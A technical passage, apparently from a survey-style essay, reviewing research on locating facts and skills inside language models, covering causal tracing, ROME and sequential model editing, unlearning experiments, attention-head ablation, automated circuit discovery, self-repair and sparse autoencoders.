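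A restored activation might only carry information that another layer uses. To check this, the researchers restored a state while holding the MLP layers for that token at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference. This suggested that the middle MLP layers recall the fact. On this account, they take the subject's name as input and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

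The method gives only a rough location. When researchers trace MLP layers, they usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one alone has little effect. *But is it really in Rome*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that restoring ten layers together does not identify a single layer that holds the whole fact.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If a middle layer stores facts, it should be possible to change one by changing that layer's weights. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They treated W, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory that returns a value v = Wk when given a key k. Unlike in Geva's account, a key here is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons, so a single fact can involve many of them. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME replaces W with

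Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key for the subject. It is the layer's activation pattern at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over a set of short random openings.
- v\* is the new value. Gradient descent finds an output for this layer that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
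- v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the layer gives now.
- C records which activation patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from patterns that other text uses heavily.
- The denominator scales the change so that Ŵk\* is exactly v\*.

The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect, and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. An edit to one subject can therefore also change the values of subjects with similar keys.

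The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements for editing methods to insert. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Editing through knowledge neurons made the new answer more likely in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

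ROME changes a fact in one direction only. After an edit to where the model places the Space Needle, the model may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, because it stores that association separately. Anyone trying to delete the fact would have to find both associations.

Meng's group also tried ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest, and they took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. But they compared averages over many facts. Someone who wants to remove one fact needs to know whether the trace for that fact shows where to edit it.

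### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They traced each fact and then used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers, one at a time. They measured success as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

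Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. For example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.75. The tracing effect for a layer was the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring layers.

If editing works better at the layer where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain.

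| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation in scores probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the near-uniform success also casts some doubt on the idea of a storage site. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the layers that ROME and its successors normally edit, yet editing still worked. Hase and colleagues got the same result with stricter measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts.

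They then tried to bring tracing and editing closer together. In one version, the editor had to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. In another, it had to make the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt used in tracing. Across five such problems and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the layer alone. The noisy-prompt version showed the clearest link, but it has little practical use. The tracing effect added almost nothing for erasing, where one would most expect the location to help. The experiments covered only simple facts in short English prompts, and no model larger than GPT-J.

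### Unlearning facts from a known location

Hase's experiments leave open the possibility that tracing had located the facts in the wrong place. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning, in which further training removes chosen knowledge, rather than replacing one answer with another. They tested LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, using a tenth of it as the forget set and the rest as the retain set.

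The researchers began with three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. Each method ranked the value vectors (each MLP neuron's output weights), and they allowed unlearning to change only the top 10%. In both models, a random 10% gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set, with everything else frozen. Whatever the model had learned about the authors in the forget set was now in a known set of weights. They then ran unlearning twice from the same starting point, once allowing changes only to the vectors that had learned the facts and once only to a different random 10%.

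They repeated this with four unlearning methods and five random seeds. The correct location had no significant advantage in any comparison. On their main measure, the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, the average scores differed by at most 0.007. They also trained the model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

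Lee and colleagues acknowledge that forcing facts into a tenth of the value vectors is artificial, and that facts learned through ordinary training may behave differently. They also looked only at MLP layers. But their experiment rules out one simple explanation for why location-based methods fail, that nobody had yet found the right place. *LACUNA* (2026) also fixes the storage location in advance, to test how precisely unlearning methods find their target.

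### Why the location might not matter

One possible explanation is that a model stores each fact in several places. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, partly because earlier work had found that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite work that found swapping layers does great damage, so they find their own version of the idea surprising: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

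But spare copies don't explain these results well. Hase's group repeated their analysis on facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, using editors that could change all of those layers, and got nearly identical results. The facts about Lee's invented authors were stored in a single known place, and the location still made no difference.

Another possible explanation is that tracing finds where information passes through a model rather than where it is stored. Tracing copies an activation, which includes everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, so it doesn't show which layer supplied the information. Hase and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. The experiment with frozen MLP layers partly counters it, because it showed that the middle layers contribute something of their own. The explanation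 also can't account for Lee's results, since Lee's group knew where the facts were without tracing.

The best explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where it is stored. ROME chooses v\* by its effect on the model's final answer, so the new value only has to outweigh what the other layers add in favour of "Seattle", and it can do that from many layers. Lee's experiment is the most direct evidence. When unlearning left the vectors holding what the model had learned about the authors unchanged and altered only other vectors, the model still appeared to have forgotten just as much.

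*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this. It identified value vectors that encode particular concepts and checked them before and after unlearning. Existing methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the old weights rather than replacing them, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this rank-one pattern can also reveal which layer someone has edited.

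Overriding knowledge prevents a behaviour much less reliably than removing the knowledge would, because another prompt or a little more training may bring it back out.

### The case for locating first

Searching for a fact's location can still be useful despite these results. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing the importance of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. In the concept-vector study, ablating the vectors directly made the model lose the associated knowledge and become harder to trick into revealing it. Knowing the right location may therefore matter more for erasing stored knowledge than for changing an answer.

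In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also defend locating a fact before editing it, as long as the location is based on an understanding of how the model recalls the fact. They found that the results of unlearning and editing depend heavily on how researchers choose the components. This is a fair reply to Hase, whose experiments tested particular ways of locating facts. It is less effective against Lee, who started with the right location and gained nothing from it. However, Lee's scores measured how well the model forgot the facts, not how easily they could return.

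A successful edit also doesn't prove that the location is correct. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch give an example where edits seem to be strong evidence for a location even though the localisation clearly fails.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in known sets of weights. A standard score identified those weights very accurately (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But knowing where a fact was stored predicted the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small added matrix instead of the original weights, gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

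They instead consider what an unlearning step would do if it could change only one group of weights. They use gradients to estimate how much forgetting the step would cause, subtract the damage it would do to other knowledge, and lower the scores of groups where it would change the model indiscriminately. The best weights depended on the unlearning method. Two closely related methods led to selections that shared only about 14% of their combined weights. They compared their approach with ten other ways of choosing weights, testing each with both methods. Theirs had the higher average in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several differences were close to zero.

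The best place to edit can also move during training, so a location found beforehand can go out of date as the weights change. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), Qian's group address this by checking partway through whether to swap some of the selected weights for others. In their hardest set of tests, this improved the result in six cases and made no difference in the other six. The median gain was tiny, so most of the benefit came from a few cases.

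### Editing many facts in sequence

Methods descended from ROME are still called "locate-then-edit", but some current work doesn't locate each fact before editing it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer, without causal tracing. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed earlier practice and edited layers 4 to 8 of both LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B for every fact. This is consistent with Hase's finding that the choice of layer matters but the causal trace for an individual fact doesn't.

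The harder problem now is making many edits without ruining the model. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one batch. AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that a sample of the model's existing keys does not use, so the outputs for those keys stay the same. Both work less well when edits arrive one at a time. Liu and colleagues found that with either method, LLaMA3-8B lost the inserted facts and its general language ability after 2,000 single edits. Inserting 10,000 facts in one batch still worked.

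They trace the failure to the way edits accumulate. In the simplest methods, edit number t changes the weights as follows:

W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ (k_t k_tᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Here k_t is the key for the new fact, r_t is the gap between the target value and the one the layer gives, and K₀ holds a sample of keys to protect. The formula has no term for earlier edits, so each new edit can move the weights equally far, and the worst-case drift grows in proportion to t. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of all earlier edits to the bracket. The bracket then grows with every edit, so the t-th change shrinks roughly as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t grows only as the logarithm of t, reaching about 10 after 10,000 edits, but it has no upper limit.

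Liu and colleagues' solution measures every gap against the original weights and keeps running totals for all the edits so far. After each new edit, the weights are what they would have been if all the edits had arrived in one batch, and the drift stays below a fixed limit. The match is exact only when edits to one layer don't affect the targets for another. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact:

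| Edits so far | New answer given | New answer given to paraphrases | Original answer kept on unrelated prompts | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model still works after 10,000 edits, which is an improvement. But it doesn't give the new answer for about half of the paraphrases, and by the researchers' own measure it rarely keeps its original answer on unrelated prompts. The general knowledge test scores barely reflect these failures. The model did better on another dataset, zsRE, where after 10,000 edits it gave the new answer for 84.5% of paraphrases and kept its original answer on 37.2% of unrelated prompts.

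Using edits to delete facts raises the same problem. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used ROME to replace the answers in TOFU's forget set with the word "dummy". The edited model passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting, which compares it with a model that never saw those answers. But it scored 0.153 on everything else, against 0.614 for the comparison model. When they used more natural replacements, such as a plausible wrong answer, the edited model often produced no output.

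Deleting everything a model knows about a person takes many edits that have to work together. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, traced 100 entities and again found the strongest effects in MLP layers. They found that separate edits for each fact about someone like Jackie Chan can conflict and leave some of the facts accessible. Their method adds a penalty that pushes all the edits in a common direction, and it made models forget more thoroughly than earlier editing and unlearning methods did. But it trains the edits to make the model answer that it doesn't know, and they could do this by overriding the facts without removing them from the weights.

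## Locating the components a skill depends on

Researchers can test a fact with one prompt, but to locate a skill such as arithmetic, they have to look for components that matter across many different inputs. Much of this work is on attention heads and relies on two kinds of experiment, ablation and activation patching.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component shows whether the model can still do a task without it. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another, as causal tracing does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs the model once on the normal prompt and once on an altered prompt without the information the task depends on.

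To test whether a component is necessary, researchers put its activation from the altered run into the normal run and check whether the answer gets worse. Causal tracing tests whether the component is sufficient, by putting its normal activation into the altered run and checking whether the answer recovers.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads both supply the right answer and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either head repairs the altered run, so each seems sufficient for the task, but removing either one from the normal run changes nothing, so neither seems necessary. An engineer who wants to delete a skill needs the test of necessity, but it will miss both heads unless the engineer removes them together.

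The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output. Suppose a head's output is 4.8 on some inputs and 5.2 on others, and later layers work properly only if it is near 5. Setting the output to its average of 5 removes only the information in the difference. Setting it to zero also removes the constant 5, which may disrupt tasks that never used that information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead.

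The average has to come from suitable text. Wang's group studied sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Each sentence repeats one name, and the model uses the repetition to rule that name out. An average over these sentences would still carry the information that some name was repeated, so the researchers averaged over sentences with three different names.

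A third option, resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, so the replacement is always a value the component actually produces. Permanently deleting a head is a zero ablation, unless the engineer adds the head's average output back as a constant.

### Finding heads by switching off random sets

The obvious way to find the attention heads a skill depends on is to switch off each head in turn, leave off the one whose removal harms the skill most, and repeat. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so finding five this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) got similar results with about 100 evaluations.

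Their method resembles pooled blood testing. If only a few people in a thousand have an infection, a laboratory can find them by testing mixtures of samples, with far fewer than a thousand tests. Bair's group switched off a random set of heads, recorded the model's accuracy, and repeated this with other sets. For school maths problems from a test called GSM8K, they used 100 sets of about 20 heads each, balanced so that each head was off about twice. They then estimated the effect of every head at once:

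x̂ = argmin_x { (1/2M)·‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ·‖x‖₁ }

- M is the number of evaluations, and y is the list of M accuracies.
- Φ is a table with a row for each evaluation and a column for each head. An entry is 1 if the head was off and 0 if it was on.
- x is the list of unknown effects, one per head, and β₀ is the accuracy with every head on.
- ‖x‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the effects, ignoring their signs. The constant λ, here 0.01, sets how heavily this total counts.

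With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknowns, many lists of effects would fit the data. The last term, a Lasso penalty, favours lists in which most effects are exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones to remove.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. In theory, the number of evaluations then needs to grow only in proportion to k·log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total. The method also assumes additivity. If removing one head lowers accuracy by 20 points and removing another lowers it by 10, removing both should lower it by about 30. This assumption fails when two heads can substitute for each other, because accuracy may drop sharply when both are removed even though it doesn't drop when only one is.

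These are the results of removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Search method | Evaluations | Change in GSM8K score | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, one head at a time | 5,120 | −55.4 points | −1.3 points |
| One pass over all heads | 1,024 | −47.9 points | −2.4 points |
| Balanced random sets | 100 | −48.4 points | −1.1 points |

The fifty-fold saving applies once the researchers know how many sets to use and how large to make them. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with nine combinations of set number and set size. Running all nine separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once.

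### What removing five heads does

Bair and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Removing the identified heads caused the largest drop on a standard test in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose GSM8K score fell by about 60 points while its average on four general tests fell by 1 point. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered that model's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so these heads matter for more than one style of question. Mean ablation had a similar effect to zero ablation, lowering GSM8K scores by an average of 36 points instead of 41.

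These drops are large, but the skill partly survives. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 78.5% to 30.1%. Removing only the head ranked most important accounted for 28 points of the loss. The second-ranked head accounted for 2.6 points and the fifth for 8.8, so either the estimated effects are rough or they don't simply add together.

The heads are also necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair's group kept the heads for a task and removed most of the others, and the model did the task quite badly, so the rest of the network does essential work too. Removing five heads may therefore block a skill while leaving most of the components it depends on in place.

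Bair's group also found "universal heads", which were important for almost everything, in the first two layers of five of the six models. Removing a single one from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths scores by 81 points, its coding scores by 63 and its general score by 38. The model also malfunctioned, for example by repeating one sentence of its reasoning or answering every programming question with a function that checks for prime numbers. The search for skill-specific heads sometimes returned universal heads, and the researchers filtered them out before measuring how specific the rest were. An engineer removing maths heads would have to do the same or risk disabling the whole model.

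The evidence that unrelated tasks survive comes mainly from four multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to longer answers. The researchers also conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly. Their results support this for Llama but not consistently for Qwen:

| Model | Change in GSM8K score | Change in coding score (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 points | −6.9 points |
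| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 points | −10.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 points | −11.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 points | −49.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 points | −36.0 points |

The most instructive failure involved WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search method found heads whose removal lowered the score much. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head lowered the score to close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the same head was just as important for MMLU, a test of general knowledge in the same format, so it probably helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. After the head is removed, the model might still give hazardous information in answer to an open question, even though the WMDP score alone would suggest that the knowledge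 was gone.

### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit includes the connections between units as well as the units themselves, so unlike a list of important heads, it explains how the heads work together. The best-known example is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the task of choosing between Mary and John. This model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads.

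They traced the circuit backwards from the answer using path patching. This form of activation patching changes what one component sends along chosen routes, leaving its other connections unchanged.

1. They looked for heads that directly changed the final scores of the two names. Three "name mover" heads copied a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Two others pushed the score of the copied name down.
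2. They looked for heads that influenced which name the name movers copied. Four heads in earlier layers steered them away from John, the repeated name.
3. They looked for what those four heads depended on. Some heads matched the second "John" to the first, and others detected the repetition by a less direct route.

Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

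Wang's group measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average logit difference, F, was 3.56 for the whole model M. To get F for the circuit C, they mean-ablated every head outside it. They then applied three tests.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
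- **Completeness:** For every set of heads K within the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do the same damage.
- **Minimality:** For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head passed with at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar for some of them.

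Completeness is the most important of these for removing a skill. If a model has two identical circuits that can each do the task alone, the first is perfectly faithful, but deleting it leaves the second one working. The completeness test detects this because deleting the first circuit's components leaves nothing of that circuit but doesn't affect the model's performance on the task.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang's group could test only a sample. Randomly chosen sets, and sets of heads with the same job, produced small gaps. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found a set with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit describes the intact model fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing heads.

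The explanation correctly predicted one failure. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating the right name should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name, John, did no harm. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the circuit is still not a self-contained part. The researchers left all the MLP layers on throughout, and the model could not do the task when they switched off every MLP layer after the first.

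### Automated searches

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so later researchers automated the search. Most methods select which edges to keep, where an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Pythia-410m, a small open model, has 80,581 edges.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to delete the edges one after another. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from an altered prompt, and deletes the edge if

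KL(p_M ‖ p_{C∖e}) < τ

Here p_M and p_{C∖e} are the next-token probabilities given by the full model and by the current circuit C without edge e. KL divergence measures how far apart they are, and is zero if they match. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

Testing every edge is expensive, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients:

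effect ≈ (a′ − a)·∂m/∂a

The signal on the edge is a in the normal run and a′ in the altered run, and m is the measure of performance. A few runs of the model are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. But the formula assumes that the slope of m stays the same between a and a′. If m is max(0, a), with a = −1 and a′ = 3, the slope at a is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the true effect is 3. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs.

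Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on four tasks in four language models. For a circuit C in a network N, they defined faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is again a logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If m is −1 with everything ablated, 3 for the full network and 2 for the circuit, then f is 3/4. The benchmark measures how far f is from 1 on average over many circuit sizes, so a perfect method scores 0 and random edges score about 0.7. One version of EAP-IG did best overall. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.01 for choosing names and 0.00 for arithmetic, but 0.22 for difficult school science questions.

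High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues checked this in a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81, while testing each edge exactly scored 0.28. The researchers suggest this may be because they could run the exact method on fewer examples, but they add that testing edges separately can mispredict what happens when several are missing.

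Newer methods have brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from combining several methods, and from dropping edges that seem to help on some samples of data and hurt on others. But the version that dropped unstable edges scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Gradient estimates can also fail altogether. *Failure by Interference* (2025) could not get reasonably faithful circuits from them for a task about balancing brackets, and went back to exact patching.

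### Different circuits for the same skill

If a skill has one circuit, repeated searches should find the same edges. Makou and colleagues tested this with a simple copying task. A model reads "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a random word, and should answer "D". The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were and repeating each search on fresh data.

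In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, two searches with equally common words shared only about 38% of all the edges that either one found. The circuits still did the same job, and in every model except the smallest, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests why the searches found different edges. It found that an edge's importance varies from input to input, even when researchers measure it exactly. When researchers then decide which edges to keep, small fluctuations in importance lead to different circuits.

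Removing a circuit reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six, although the circuits in the largest model contained only about 3% of its edges. This is much stronger evidence of necessity than Bair's partial drops, but copying is a much simpler skill. The result also doesn't show what else depends on those edges.

Deleting a whole component, such as a head, because one of its edges is in a circuit would also cut many connections that the search never selected. Many studies include such connections when they test a circuit, because they keep every output of any component that has at least one edge in it. Makou's group found that this can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

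Makou's results also complicate the benchmark rankings, which favour EAP-IG. When Makou made the two methods' circuits the same size, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not form a working path. The benchmark averages over many circuit sizes and measures a preference between two answers, which may explain the different ranking.

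The way researchers score circuits is itself a source of error, according to Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, the score favoured the worse one in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even with resample ablation. They also made pairs by editing published circuits, and found that the error rate depended heavily on the type of ablation:

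| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the altered signals that a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. A circuit may score well because it still works with those signals, rather than because it does what the full model does. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong ranking reversed in 96. However, they used resample ablation to decide which circuit was better, which gives the resample column an advantage. The table is therefore better evidence that the three types of ablation disagree than that zero ablation is wrong.

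### Self-repair after an ablation

Wang's group switched off all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that supply the answer, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name to the output. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Only four of them had behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

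When a component is removed, later components can compensate for it, which is called self-repair. This happens immediately, without changes to the remaining weights, because the later components receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. Wang's group guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

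One study ablated whole layers, one at a time, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When it ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's score. If such a layer had directly added 1 point to the score, removing it would lower the final score by only about 0.3.

Part of the repair came from later attention layers contributing more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score, but lowered it less once the answer had less support. This second kind of repair doesn't need a spare copy of anything, since it only reduces an existing effect.

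Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation. DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that score, and ΔDE is the change in that amount. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

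Possibly 30% of this self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model calculates its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly stronger. If no later component reacts, the change in the score is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

where S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss disappears without any other head taking over. Zero ablation can change the size of the stream especially strongly. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, it could even raise the right token's score when the head had been helping.

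Because of self-repair, ablating one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads that have backups. The random sets in Bair's experiments don't solve this. If each set contains 2% of the heads, a set that includes a particular head has only about a 2% chance of including any particular backup. The slow, repeated search is better at finding backups because it keeps the heads it has already chosen switched off while it looks for the next, so backups can show up in later rounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the heads it chose did more damage than switching off those chosen in a single pass, on all four skills that Bair's group compared. Rhyming, for example, dropped by 59 points with the repeated search and 43 with the single pass. Backups may be part of the reason, although the researchers didn't test this.

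An engineer can use the same approach to remove a skill, searching again after each cut until no replacement heads appear. But each round removes more of the network, and the replacement heads may also serve other functions.

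## Choosing the unit: neurons, features, experts or components of the weights

Some of that collateral damage may come from removing the wrong kind of unit. Engineers chose attention heads and neurons as parts of the transformer's design, and knowledge that looks scattered across them may be concentrated in a few units of another kind.

### Three features in two neurons

As a small example of superposition, suppose a layer has two neurons but stores three features. The second column below gives both neurons' activations when only that row's feature is present, and the other columns give what remains after three different cuts.

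| Feature | Before | First neuron deleted | Second neuron deleted | Feature two's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) |
| Two | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Three | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.75, −0.43) |

Each of the three features starts as an arrow of length 1. Deleting the first neuron erases feature one and shortens the other two by about 13%. Deleting the second leaves feature one intact but makes the other two indistinguishable. Deleting neurons therefore cannot remove feature two alone.

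In the last column, the unit is a direction. Removing it means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along feature two's arrow. This eliminates feature two and makes the others 13% shorter, but they stay easy to tell apart. The network is the same in every column, but feature two has its own unit only in the last.

An engineer can avoid even the 13% by subtracting feature two's arrow only when feature two is present. To detect it, the engineer multiplies the activations by the arrow, entry by entry, adds up the results, and counts a negative total as zero. This gives 1 when feature two is present alone and 0 when either of the others is present alone. The method works less well when features coincide. If features one and two are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), the total is only 0.5, and half of feature two remains. The conditional subtraction also requires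 extra computation alongside the model, which anyone with a copy of the weights could leave out.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the features in a real layer. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

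z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z_j is how active feature j is, d_j is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function f sets most of the z's to zero. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which favours accurate reconstructions that use few active features. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the dictionary had 73,728 directions for a 2,304-dimensional stream.

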